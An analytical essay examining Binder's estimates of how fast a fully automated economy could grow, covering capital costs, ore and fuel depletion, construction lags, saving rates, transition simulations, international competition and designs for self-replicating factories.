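Replacing labour has a small effect because the replacements are cheap relative to the work they do. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body, running almost continuously, does the physical work of about four full-time employees. A server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, does the mental work of about 130. In the fastest-growing economy, making robots takes up 1.4 per cent of output and data centres 0.5 per cent. Construction takes up 19.5 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent today, and machinery 17.1 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent today.

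If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate at emergency utilization falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and the economy doubles every 1.5 years. Binder has since written that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. That understates the effect, since his own figures show growth falling by about two-fifths, but the economy would still double in about two years even at current utilization. Computing costs could also be more than ten times higher. The computing figure comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of how much computation would match a human brain, and his plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. In an online comment under the name djbinder, Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could greatly slow growth, though he expects them to fall too quickly for the slowdown to last.

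### Ores and fuels

Expansion at these rates would soon use up the best mineral deposits. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock means mining roughly another 800 million tonnes, about as much as people have mined in all of history. The remaining ore is poorer, and when the share of metal in the ore halves, miners must dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of copper, which roughly doubles the capital needed.

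Copper ore today contains about 0.5 per cent copper on average. Binder expects the poorest ore in use to contain 0.37 per cent by the time the economy has doubled, 0.25 per cent at five times its present size and 0.15 per cent at ten times. Mining a tonne of copper would then take 1.4, 2 and 3.3 times as much capital as it does today. Below about 0.1 per cent, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains of ore, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

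Copper is the most serious case among the metals that industry uses in bulk, but aluminium can substitute for it. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current but weighs half as much, and there is no practical geological limit on aluminium supply. Iron matters most to an economy that builds machines, and at ten times today's output its mines would need only 1.4 times as much capital per tonne. Some minor metals look worse. Dysprosium, used in magnets that must work at high temperatures, occurs mixed with much larger amounts of other rare earths, so a tenfold expansion might raise the capital needed per tonne sevenfold. Overall, Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, because mining is a small part of the economy.

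These estimates stop at an economy ten times today's size, which is 3.3 doublings, or between three and four years of growth at one doubling a year. They are reasonable evidence that ores would not prevent hypergrowth from starting, but they do not show that it could continue for a decade.

Oil would run short before natural gas or coal. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and roughly 1,500 billion remain. About a third of past consumption went into building today's capital stock. On that basis, Binder calculates that doubling the economy would take another 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and growing it fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than the Earth can supply with current technology. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

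A growing machine economy would probably have to electrify, and clean power takes more capital. With nuclear power at projected 2030 costs, the growth rate at emergency utilization falls from 0.79 to 0.50. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, it falls to 0.45, or to 0.37 at 2023 costs. Each figure assumes that one technology supplies the whole grid, and none includes extra transmission lines or backup. The solar figures are probably too high, because four hours of storage would not carry an all-solar grid through the night.

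Binder's main estimate only partly includes this slowdown. He represents poorer ores and the change of energy source together by doubling the capital that mining needs, which lowers the rate only from 0.79 to 0.70. Starting from 0.45 or 0.50 instead, and allowing for similar construction delays, gives a rate of a little over 0.4 and a doubling time of about 1.6 to 1.7 years. For an economy that gives up fossil fuels, this is a better guide than 1.2 years. It is also closer to Binder's later statement that electrification at today's costs would bring the doubling time nearer to two years than one. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he studies how far redesigned solar power could raise the limit.

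### Delays and saving

A machine produces nothing while it sits in a crate or a half-built factory. This delay slows growth more in a fast-growing economy, because the economy is larger by the time a batch of machines starts work, so the batch adds proportionally less to it. In the two-industry example, 79 machines a year go into replacement and expansion. If each starts work half a year after it is made, the growth rate falls from 0.43 to 0.34 and the doubling time rises from 1.6 to 2 years. Even with a lag of two years, the economy doubles every three years.

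For the American economy, Binder uses an average lag of one month for equipment and six months for structures. A six-month lag corresponds to about a year of construction, because materials are added throughout the year and wait six months on average. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. If the average lag were half a year for equipment and two years for structures, which corresponds to four years of construction, the growth rate at emergency utilization, before any allowance for depletion, would be 0.46 instead of 0.79. Hypergrowth is therefore possible even when construction is slow by present standards, if owners reinvest everything.

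They would not reinvest everything, of course. To estimate how much people would consume, Binder uses a standard model named after the economist Frank Ramsey, in which output grows at

(*r* − *ρ*)/*η*.

Here *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, which should include the chance that a catastrophe prevents them from enjoying it, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Setting *ρ* at 0.1 and *η* at 1.5 reproduces Binder's published rates at all four levels of utilization. At emergency utilization, the maximum rate of 0.59 falls to 0.32, so people reinvest a little over half of what remains after replacing worn-out capital.

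The result is sensitive to *η*, which most estimates put between 1 and 2. With *ρ* still at 0.1, an *η* of 1 gives a doubling time of 1.4 years and an *η* of 2 gives 2.8 years. Plausible disagreement about how much people value future consumption therefore changes the result more than any of the ore estimates do. If the economy also electrified and its maximum rate were 0.4, the central values would give growth of 0.2 a year and a doubling time of 3.5 years. That would be far faster than any advanced economy has grown on record, but short of hypergrowth.

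Binder elsewhere gives a shorter doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. This seems to assume a maximum growth rate of about 0.8 per year, before accounting for depletion and delays. With a rate of 0.59 per year, reinvesting half of net output would double the economy in 28 months.

He also doubts that the Ramsey model describes what would happen, because it has a single planner running an isolated economy, whereas in reality firms compete for markets and countries for power. After two years at a maximum growth rate of 0.8 a year, a country that reinvests everything will have about twice the output of a rival that started equal but reinvests half. Fear of falling behind could push reinvestment well above what consumers would choose. This is plausible for rival states, but it makes the growth rate depend on politics as much as on technology.

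### Changing the methods of production

American firms chose their 2017 production methods for an economy with expensive workers and low interest rates, and an automated economy would have neither. In a later instalment, Binder lets methods change, but only to ones that firms use now or have used before. He also gives each industry its own construction lag, on the assumption that AI would eliminate regulatory delays and build as fast as the best current projects. With these changes, his starting growth rate is 0.68 a year, before accounting for depletion and saving.

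The most certain gain comes from removing everything that exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments, staff canteens and drivers' cabs. This raises the rate to 0.88, and offices account for the largest part of the gain. The change requires no new technology, and an economy without workers plainly would not need most of these.

Growth would also be faster if average factories were run to the standard of the best. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes AI could remove only a third of the spread in productivity, through better management and equipment, because the rest reflects location, pricing and measurement error. The effect on growth is modest, partly because some good plants are ahead because they save labour, which would already be cheap.

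High interest rates would also favour cheap equipment that wears out quickly. In an economy that doubles every year, output grows more than a billionfold over the life of a machine that lasts 30 years. For almost all of that time, the machine is a negligible part of the capital stock, so building it to last wastes resources that could have made more machines now. It is uncertain how much capital lighter construction would save. Binder's upper estimates for each type of equipment came from the AI model Claude, and he says no measurements support them.

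Cheap labour would have a similar effect, since firms could use more robots and less specialised machinery. Binder estimates that machine labour would cost about 8 per cent of present wages, which is far outside the range economists have used to estimate how firms respond to wages. With all four changes, his central estimate reaches 1.28 a year.

Binder then uses historical data to approach the same question. The maximum growth rate calculated from American tables has more than halved since 1947, because firms have spent seven decades replacing workers with machinery. A steel mill of 1947 employed many more people but tied up less capital per tonne of steel. If robots cost little, the old mill could be the better choice. He identifies 97 products similar enough to compare across the decades and has a computer choose the best recipe for each from five sets of tables between 1947 and 2017.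 If he allows this only for the most comparable goods and removes the facilities for humans, the maximum rate is 1.12. With all 97 products, best-practice management and lighter equipment, it is between 1.69 and 1.84.

From this, he takes a central range of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every 4 to 8 months. Applying the same saving formula would lengthen the doubling time to between 7 and 14 months. He has not recalculated the effects of depletion for the new methods.

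The lower end of the range is more plausible than the upper end. Hamburger and colleagues did the same exercise in 1966. When they let their program choose between the recipes of 1939 and 1947, the growth factor rose to 2.58, compared with 2.39 and 2.22 for the two years separately. Adding options can never lower the result, and the program will tend to choose recipes that look productive only because of errors in the data, which pushes the estimate upward. Hamburger and colleagues warned that their calculation counted a dollar's worth of 1939 bus as equal to a dollar's worth of 1947 bus. Binder limits this problem by comparing physical units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours where he can, but for many of the 97 products, including most machinery, he must use sales adjusted for inflation.

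### How far the numbers can be trusted

Binder checked his American result against 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. He used coarser tables with 45 industries, assumed free labour and left utilization at its current level. The growth rates he calculated for sixteen of the countries range from 0.39 a year (Germany) to 0.68 (France) and average 0.54, the same as for the United States. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on peculiarities of American industry.

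The two exceptions show how the method can go wrong. Ireland's rate is 1.14 because multinational companies book profits there that they earned with factories elsewhere, which inflates output relative to the capital in the country. The United Kingdom's rate of 0.92 appears to reflect faulty data on capital. Binder reasonably excludes both. But because the calculation is in dollars, favourable accounting rules can raise the rate just as productive factories can, and smaller distortions of this kind would be hard to spot in the other sixteen countries.

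The maximum growth rate does not depend on relative prices between industries. If the price of all energy doubled, every entry for energy in the tables would change, but the rate would stay the same. Measuring in dollars is a problem only within each industry, because the tables treat a dollar's worth of one machine as interchangeable with a dollar's worth of any other.

Suppose the machine industry in the two-industry example makes two products. Ordinary machines take 0.56 units of capital per unit of output and special tools take 5. If special tools are 10 per cent of output, the average is 1, as before. If a fast-growing economy needs them to be 30 per cent, the average rises to 1.9 and the growth rate falls from 0.43 to 0.24, but the table would still give 0.43. If the growing economy needed no special tools, the true rate would be 0.62. This matters for Binder's estimate because machinery's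 share of the economy rises sixteenfold, and the extra machines may not resemble today's average.

The American tables are also less detailed than they seem. The recipes distinguish 398 industries, but the capital data cover only about 70 groups, so every industry in a group gets the same capital intensity. Computer chips are an obvious concern, since making them requires some of the most specialised equipment in the world. Commenting as djbinder, Binder doubts that chips would hold growth back, because making them needs only a small part of total capital and firms could offset long lead times by expanding early. He adds that a larger sector could hide a bottleneck and that he has not investigated this in detail.

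Finer tables could raise or lower the estimate. For the United States, going from 45 industries to 398 raises the rate from 0.54 to 0.61. Hamburger and colleagues cite a proof that combining different goods into one can raise the calculated growth rate but never lower it, while combining different processes can lower it but never raise it. Official tables do both, so nobody can tell in advance whether they make the estimate too high or too low. Hamburger and colleagues also warn that small changes in the tables can greatly alter the calculated mix of industries, so Binder's figures for the shares of construction or machinery deserve less confidence than his overall rate.

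The model also treats the United States as a closed economy. It assumes that each American industry would make the goods in its category that are now imported, using the industry's average mix of inputs, even if American firms currently make only some of those goods. A real expansion would require either continued trade or factories for the goods American firms don't make, and the tables do not include the costs of those factories.

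Refining the tables could not test the assumption of full automation. They record what a steelworks buys and owns and how much it pays its workers, but not whether robots could do the workers' jobs. Binder converts the wage bill into robots and computing at a fixed price, and so counts a task that machines cannot do at all as one they do cheaply.

Binder's work has not been peer reviewed. He published it as a series of online posts, and he says that he wrote the appendices with heavy AI assistance and that they are less polished than the main text. The appendices contain the equations, data sources and depletion estimates, and they are inconsistent about natural gas. One passage gives it enough headroom for an economy eight to ten times larger, while another groups it with oil as unable to support more than about a doubling. Binder has also corrected the main results once, in May 2026, when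 more realistic figures for robots and computing moderately lowered the growth rates.

None of these problems alone looks large enough to lengthen the doubling time from one or two years to several decades. For that, the economy would have to need roughly ten times as much capital per unit of output as the tables record, or owners would have to reinvest very little. An error of a factor of two is quite possible, and would be enough to decide whether growth met the two-year threshold. The calculated rate also applies only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has about a sixteenth of the machinery production that mix requires, and would take several years to reach it.

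## How long the shift from today's economy would take

Even if machines could do every job tomorrow, output would not immediately start doubling every year or two. Americans mostly produce consumer goods and services, and a restaurant can't make machine tools, so much of the early effort would go into building the industries that make machines. Binder's estimates of how long this would take start from full automation, so they don't include the years engineers would need to achieve it.

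### An automated sector with outside investment

Binder begins with a simple model. Each year, investors put a share *f* of the existing economy's output, *Y*, into a fully automated sector. The sector also reinvests all its own net output, so its capital, *K*, would grow at the maximum rate *r* even without them. Together these give

d*K*/d*t* = *rK* + *fY*.

A sector that starts from nothing then has, after *t* years, capital of

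*K* = (*fY*/*r*) × (e^(*rt*) − 1).

If each unit of yearly output takes *k* units of capital, the sector produces as much as the old economy once *K* reaches *kY*. Provided that the old economy has stayed the same size, total output has then doubled. This happens after

(1/*r*) × ln(1 + *rk*/*f*) years.

Binder sets *k* at 3, roughly the American figure. Private investment in the United States is about 18 per cent of GDP, and structures, equipment and housing account for 13 points of that. He treats 13 per cent as a rough upper limit for *f*, since the rest of the economy makes things that an automated sector couldn't use. With *r* at 0.6, the first doubling takes about 4.5 years. If investors put in only 0.1 per cent of output, it takes about 12.5 years.

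Most of the increase comes late. With *f* at 13 per cent, the automated sector adds 6 per cent to total output after one year, 17 per cent after two, 36 per cent after three and 72 per cent after four. The second doubling of total output takes only another 1.8 years.

Cutting outside investment, *f*, tenfold delays the first doubling by only a little under four years, because the sector soon supplies most of its own growth. If the sector could not add to its own capital, doubling the total would take 23 years with 13 per cent of output invested each year.

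Two of the inputs are questionable, though the errors partly cancel. Setting *f* at 13 per cent uses all investment in buildings and equipment, including what the old economy needs to replace its worn-out capital. If two-thirds of that investment went to replacement, the first doubling would take a little over six years. But a sector that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting its net output must produce at least 0.6 units a year from each unit of capital, so *k* should be about 1.7 for that sector instead of 3. With both changes, the first doubling would take 5.3 years.

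### The shift industry by industry

Binder also simulates the shift with the 2017 input-output tables, reduced to 71 industries because the full set takes too long to solve. In his model, a planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its installed equipment allows. Output must first cover the inputs that industries use up, the replacement of worn-out capital, and household consumption at today's level. Only the remainder can go into new capacity. Net exports also stay at today's level, so the extra production has to come from American factories.

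Machinery and metals grow fastest, with output doubling within months, because the economy now makes far less of them than fast growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest, since power stations need a lot of capital and energy is already a large part of the economy. Every industry uses energy, so Binder takes the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table gives the number of years until utility output reaches each level.

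| Scenario | Twice today's output | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing, current utilization | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing replace labour, current utilization | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing replace labour, emergency utilization | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

In the middle row, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. By then, the economy is close to its fastest-growing mix, which would double every 1.3 years in these coarser tables. Running equipment day and night shortens the first doubling by almost two years, partly because existing factories can produce more before anyone builds new ones.

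If plants run at emergency utilization, the number of robots rises from almost none to about 20 million after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. Binder finds the early growth broadly similar to Epoch AI's estimates of what robot suppliers could deliver. At his assumed price of $30,000 each, 20 million robots would cost $600 billion, or about 2 per cent of the value of the buildings and equipment that American firms already own. Energy and raw materials limit the economy much more than the supply of robots does.

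The results hardly depend on whether the planner aims for electricity, tanks or shoes, because of the turnpike theorem, which Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow set out in 1958. A planner with enough time should move the economy to the mix of production that grows fastest, keep it there for most of the period and turn to the desired goods only at the end. Similarly, a driver on a long trip should join the motorway even if the nearest entrance is in the wrong direction, and leave it only near the destination.

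Suppose a machine-building plant starts with one unit of capacity and can spend each year either doubling its capacity or building one shoe factory per unit of capacity. Over ten years, a planner who builds shoe factories from the start ends up with 10, while one who expands the plant for nine years and builds shoe factories only in the tenth ends up with 512. Over three years, expanding first yields only 4 shoe factories, compared with 3 from building them from the start. The theorem therefore applies to patient planners, and investors who want their money back quickly have much less reason to expand the plant first.

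### Lags, saving and old buildings

In the basic simulation, new capacity starts producing immediately and consumption never rises. The planner reinvests more than 60 per cent of output by the second year and almost 90 per cent by the fourth, which Binder agrees no real economy would do. He therefore adds construction lags and limits on saving. The table shows how many years utilities then take to double and quadruple today's output at emergency utilization.

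| Limit on the share of output saved | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 and 3.8 | 4.1 and 6.0 | 5.6 and 7.8 |
| 50 per cent | 2.6 and 4.5 | 4.3 and 6.6 | 5.8 and 8.4 |
| 30 per cent | 3.8 and 6.6 | 5.3 and 8.5 | 6.7 and over 10 |

Binder considers an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic for an economy with robot builders, and thinks a first doubling in four to five years is most plausible. Saving more than about 70 per cent does not help, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster.

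He calls a saving rate of 30 per cent conservative, but Americans now reinvest only about a fifth of what they produce. At that rate, the first doubling takes almost six years even with no lag. If saving is limited to 30 per cent of output, the second doubling takes 2.8 years with no lag and 3.2 years with a half-year lag, which is too slow to count as hypergrowth. With a 50 per cent limit, it takes 1.9 years with no lag and 2.3 years with the lag. With present methods, the economy would therefore probably not reach hypergrowth by its second doubling unless owners saved at least about half of output. These figures assume that industries keep using fossil fuels as they do now, and switching to clean power would slow growth further.

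Consumption could rise during the shift without stopping it. Several industries already sell their entire surplus to households, so the planner needs about a year to add capacity before everyone can consume more. After that, if there is no construction lag, even fairly fast growth in consumption lengthens the first doubling from 2.4 to 3.2 years.

Converting old buildings would save very little time. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, much of it in housing, shops, offices and hospitals, and a machine-building economy would need fewer of these. Binder lets the planner demolish them and reuse the materials, but even if nothing were lost, this would bring the first doubling forward by only a few months. People are still using most of these buildings, and houses are poorly suited to being factories. Postponing purchases of cars, furniture and other durable goods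 would also make almost no difference, since they are less than 2 per cent of consumption.

Binder points out two simplifications that work in opposite directions. The simulation begins with a mature automated economy, whereas real builders would need time to learn how to put up factories with robots. But it also begins with today's industries, and by the time machines could do every job, firms would probably have built many more robot and chip factories. He does not estimate which effect is larger.

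### Investors in place of a planner

A planner can expand every industry at once towards a single goal. In a market, thousands of firms would decide separately, without knowing how much the others planned to expand. Binder expects firms to build automated factories because they would be profitable, costing little more than ordinary ones and needing no workers.

Uncertainty would weaken this incentive. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which simulates how AI investment and economic growth affect each other, also uses a planner but includes a cost for expanding capital quickly. In an optional version, the planner does not know how much computing power automating work takes and has to learn from the results. Epoch expects this uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation, compared with the standard version in which the planner foresees everything.

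Firms might also wait for one another. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) describes an economy in which a firm's decision to automate depends on what it expects other firms to do. From some starting points, firms can end up either replacing workers or keeping them and assisting them with AI, depending on which they expect other firms to do. A maker of electrical transformers would face a similar choice during an industrial boom, because new capacity would pay only if the boom lasted. Firms would have no reason to wait if automation were profitable whatever other firms did. Binder's six-week payback for a robot suggests that it would be, but a transformer factory takes much longer to recover its cost.

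Funding could also run short. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers' savings fund part of the investment in automation, while automation can reduce the wages those savings come from. Automation that happens too fast can therefore destroy its own source of funds. They use "breakaway" for the point at which saving from the income of capital and artificial labour is enough to maintain and extend automation.

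In Binder's simple model, this danger passes quickly. The automated sector's own reinvestment overtakes the outside money after 0.69/*r* years, where *r* is the sector's own annual growth rate, however much investors put in. At a rate of 0.6, this takes 14 months, so wages would have to collapse almost immediately to cause serious trouble. If the sector's owners consumed half of its net output, its own growth rate would fall to 0.3 and it would depend on outside money for 2.3 years. Edhan and Hellman also find that shifting income from workers to machine owners can bring breakaway closer even if total output falls, because it increases saving from non-labour income.

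Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. Households would buy less at the higher prices. The planner in Binder's simulation never allows this, so the shift could be faster than in the simulation, but it would also be unpopular. In a comment on *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, a reader warns that wages could fall while energy, materials and borrowing became more expensive, leaving many people unable to repay or refinance their debts.

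Another reader doubts that anyone would want so much output, and asks who would buy a car every other day. Binder partly answers this by estimating that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That demand would support a little over three doublings, if the owners of the machines are willing to supply people who cannot pay much. Further growth would need another purpose, and someone replying to the reader suggests an arms race, which has no natural limit.

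The planner also has information that no real authority has. In a comment on Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, a listener argues that very capable AI could work out what resources a chair requires but might still need prices to find out how much people want it. This gap in information matters less for an economy that mainly builds machines than for one that serves consumers, because engineers can calculate most of what building machines requires.

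### Permits, shortages and trade

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* assumes away regulatory delays. It also leaves out the backlogs of several years for turbines and transformers, because they measure the length of the queue rather than the time it takes to build the equipment. That is reasonable for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, since it would have enough turbine factories. But during the shift, firms would have to wait in those queues. The 71-industry simulation limits each industry's capacity, but the official tables put transformers and household appliances in the same industry, so spare capacity for making washing machines counts as capacity for making transformers.

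The power industry already faces a mild version of the strain that rapid industrial growth would cause. According to *The Rise of AI*, an analysis of data centres and the American grid, developers plan hundreds of sites that would each draw more than 300 megawatts, and often want them finished within two or three years. Utilities have never had to supply such large sites so quickly. They are used to flat demand and are short of equipment and workers. They must also keep the grid reliable and avoid passing the cost on to households. Robots could eventually ease the shortage of workers, but they would not resolve the conflict over who pays.

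The effect of permits depends on whether they delay construction or cap it. If every power station needs two years of paperwork but officials can handle any number of applications, firms can apply early, so growth starts two years late and then proceeds at the same rate. A cap on annual approvals is much more restrictive. If a country has 100 power stations and officials approve 10 new ones a year, the first doubling takes 10 years and the second takes 20, however fast the robots work. Binder's claim that regulation only delays growth therefore holds for slow paperwork but not for a cap that officials keep in place.

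Other models of economic change also show frictions delaying a shift without changing its outcome. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) simulates a carbon tax that moves an economy to 50 per cent renewable energy. Higher costs of adjusting the capital stock slow the move but don't change the final levels of output and consumption. This supports Binder only to a limited extent, because those costs affect only the speed of adjustment, while a government ban on robot factories would also change the outcome.

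Trade could shorten or lengthen the shift. Binder keeps net exports at their present level, so his planner cannot speed up the first years by running a trade deficit to buy more foreign machine tools. He also assumes that the United States can keep getting the goods it imports today. If other countries stopped selling some of them, American firms would first have to build the missing industries.

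### Whether competition would prevent restraint

Binder accepts that adoption will take time, but he thinks a delay of a few years matters little compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. He expects AI workers to spread through the economy more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or railways, and notes that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. That speed is better evidence for offices than for steelworks, because a firm can start using software the same day but must wait for someone to build its robots.

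Binder thinks it would be very hard to stop growth altogether. If one American state banned the robots, builders would move to the next. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots. In Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, he similarly tells Fin Moorhouse that competition makes restraint on growth unstable. A forum user who reposted the interview objects that Binder's work shows rapid growth is possible but barely addresses how likely it is.

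The pressure to compete would build slowly at first. Suppose two equal countries can both automate fully, and one starts investing 13 per cent of its output while the other waits two years. In Binder's simple model, the first country's total output is only 17 per cent larger than the second's when the second begins. Four years later it is twice as large, and the ratio eventually approaches 3.3. A government that watched only total output might therefore think waiting did little harm. Its military planners would probably notice the danger sooner, because the output of machinery doubles within months and the same industry can make weapons.

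Binder's argument also holds only if a country can go ahead alone. A small country that doubled its output every year could in principle outgrow all the others, but a small economy has low closure, so it would have to import chips, machine tools and many materials, and the few countries that make them could refuse to sell. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that such bans leak, but a whole supply chain is hard to smuggle. An agreement among the main industrial countries might therefore last much longer than Binder suggests, though a ban in only one of them would not hold the others back.

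The historical evidence is mixed. *Regimes and industrialization*, a study of most of the world's countries over 200 years, concludes that autocracies may have a significant advantage in industrialising. It attributes this to differences in regimes' supporters, security concerns and available policies. Davidson and MacAskill likewise discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial race that follows. The study's finding supports the view that some government would go ahead, but it also suggests that competition does not push all governments equally hard, since democracies have had rivals too.

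The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2021) argues that great powers rise when their institutions are good at spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, and he questions whether leading in a new industry makes a country powerful. If he is right, a government could welcome robot factories and still gain little for years, and its rivals would have less reason to hurry.

Competition also leaves room for regulation short of a ban. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* argues that the United States could govern AI effectively without losing its lead over China. Similar reasoning applies to factories. A country two years ahead could use one year for inspections and permits and still be ahead. If it used up the whole lead, it would face the pressure that Binder describes.

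## Designs for factories that copy themselves

Binder's growth rates apply to a complete industrial economy. Several engineers have proposed starting instead with a seed factory, the smallest set of machines that could grow into a larger industry by making its own equipment. If a few dozen kinds of machine were enough, engineers would not have to automate the whole modern supply chain before growth began. But a seed factory with a billionth of world industry's output would need 30 doublings to match it, which would take 30 years at one doubling a year.

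### Von Neumann's constructor

John von Neumann, who devised the growth model behind Binder's calculation, also studied whether a machine could copy itself. An old objection was that the machine would need a complete description of itself. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to describe itself too, and so on without end. Von Neumann's design avoids this regress by using the description in two ways. The machine first follows the instructions on a memory tape to build a new machine with a blank tape. It then copies the instructions onto the blank tape without following them, and switches the new machine on.

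*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes how von Neumann's machine builds. It moves through a "sea" of spare parts, picks one up, checks whether the tape calls for it, and throws it back if not. When it finds two parts that belong together, it joins them. Von Neumann described this version only informally. His rigorous proof is for an abstract version, a grid of cells in which each cell has 29 possible states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours.

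Von Neumann's proof shows that self-copying involves no logical contradiction. It offers little guidance on engineering, because it assumes that ready-made parts are freely available. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports an estimate that a physical version of his machine would contain at least 32,000 parts, including motors, batteries and vacuum tubes.

Copying gets easier as the supplied parts get more complex. In an extreme case that Freitas and Gilbreath mention, a robot copies itself by putting a fuse into a second robot that lacks only the fuse. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes a real robot from 2003 that did somewhat better. It could assemble a copy of itself in 135 seconds, but only from prepared subsystems, so it is evidence about assembly and not about smelting metal or making motors.

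### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA-sponsored team designed a 100-tonne seed factory that would land on the Moon and expand using raw lunar soil. Mining robots would carry soil to a chemical plant, which would extract metals and other materials. Casting machines and lasers would turn these into parts, which robots would assemble into more of the factory. Solar cells would supply the power. The factory would stand on basalt slabs, which paving robots would make by melting soil with focused sunlight.

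| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6.1–7.2 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Navigation network | 1 |
| Total | 63–146 |

The ranges show how little the team knew about the most important machines. The high estimate for fabrication is about 150 times the low one, which cannot include the three tonnes the study lists separately for making electronics.

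The team chose the mass and the copying time before making these estimates. It picked 100 tonnes partly because NASA could plausibly land that much, roughly the payload of four Apollo missions, and one year as a provisional "strawman" figure. It then estimated the machinery needed to make 100 tonnes of components a year. At that output, a seed in the table's range would take 0.6 to 1.5 years to make its own weight. This is a useful consistency check, but Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers crude.

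In the study's growth table, each of these working years takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night. One doubling per working year is therefore one every two calendar years, which only just counts as hypergrowth.

The study also describes a faster path, in which all the existing factories work together on each new one. Output would then pass a million tonnes a year after ten working years, compared with 51,200 tonnes if each factory builds its own copy. The formula for the faster path overestimates growth. It gives 12,367 factories after ten working years, but setting up the seed takes the first of those years. In the other nine, a factory that makes its own weight in a year could multiply at most about 8,100-fold (e⁹), even if every new kilogram started work at once.

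### How much of itself a factory can make

The NASA team also calculated closure for the chemical elements. For each element, the soil that the factory must process per kilogram of new factory is

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*),

where *O* is the element's share of the factory's mass, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 0.93. Lunar soil contains 14.4 parts per million of copper. A factory that was 1 per cent copper would therefore have to process about 750 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of itself. Aluminium makes up 6.8 per cent of the soil, so a factory that was 10 per cent aluminium would need only 1.6 kilograms. The NASA design accordingly uses aluminium wire.

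If the plant extracts every element from the same soil, the hardest one to obtain determines how much soil it needs. With the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s, the factory would need 2,984 kilograms of soil for each kilogram it builds. The NASA design uses 18 elements and would need 45 kilograms. In either case, 2 to 14 kilograms would be enough for more than 90 per cent closure, and obtaining the last few per cent would multiply the digging by ten to a thousand. Freitas and Gilbreath therefore suggest that importing the last 5 to 10 per cent from Earth may be cheaper. Engineers call such imports "vitamin parts", because the factory needs them in small amounts and cannot make them.

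Having the right elements does not guarantee the right parts. A factory that lacks a bearing can add a machine that makes bearings, but that machine has parts of its own, some of which may be new. Suppose the first design has *N* kinds of parts, and making each kind requires *m* new kinds on average. The complete list then has

*N* / (1 − *m*)

kinds. A design with 1,000 kinds grows to 2,000 if *m* is 0.5, to 10,000 if it is 0.9 and to 100,000 if it is 0.99. If *m* is 1 or more, the list never ends. Industry as a whole has complete closure, but Freitas and Gilbreath concede that nobody knows the smallest size that would work.

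Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, is a real example of high closure. Ford supplied it with ore, coal and rubber from his own mines and plantations, and it made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines. Freitas and Merkle credit it with almost complete closure in the manufacture of cars. But it covered 1,100 acres and employed people throughout. To copy itself, it would also have had to make its own furnaces, presses and machine tools.

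Closure also depends on the unit of measurement. The table shows a hypothetical machine that weighs a tonne, has 1,000 parts and sells for $50,000.

| Component | Mass (kg) | Number of parts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal parts made in the factory | 950 | 700 | $20,000 |
| Imported bearings and cutting tools | 30 | 200 | $10,000 |
| Imported lubricants and reagents | 15 | – | $2,000 |
| Imported chips and sensors | 5 | 100 | $18,000 |

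The factory can make 95 per cent of its own parts by mass, 70 per cent by number and 40 per cent by value, but it cannot complete a single working machine without imports.

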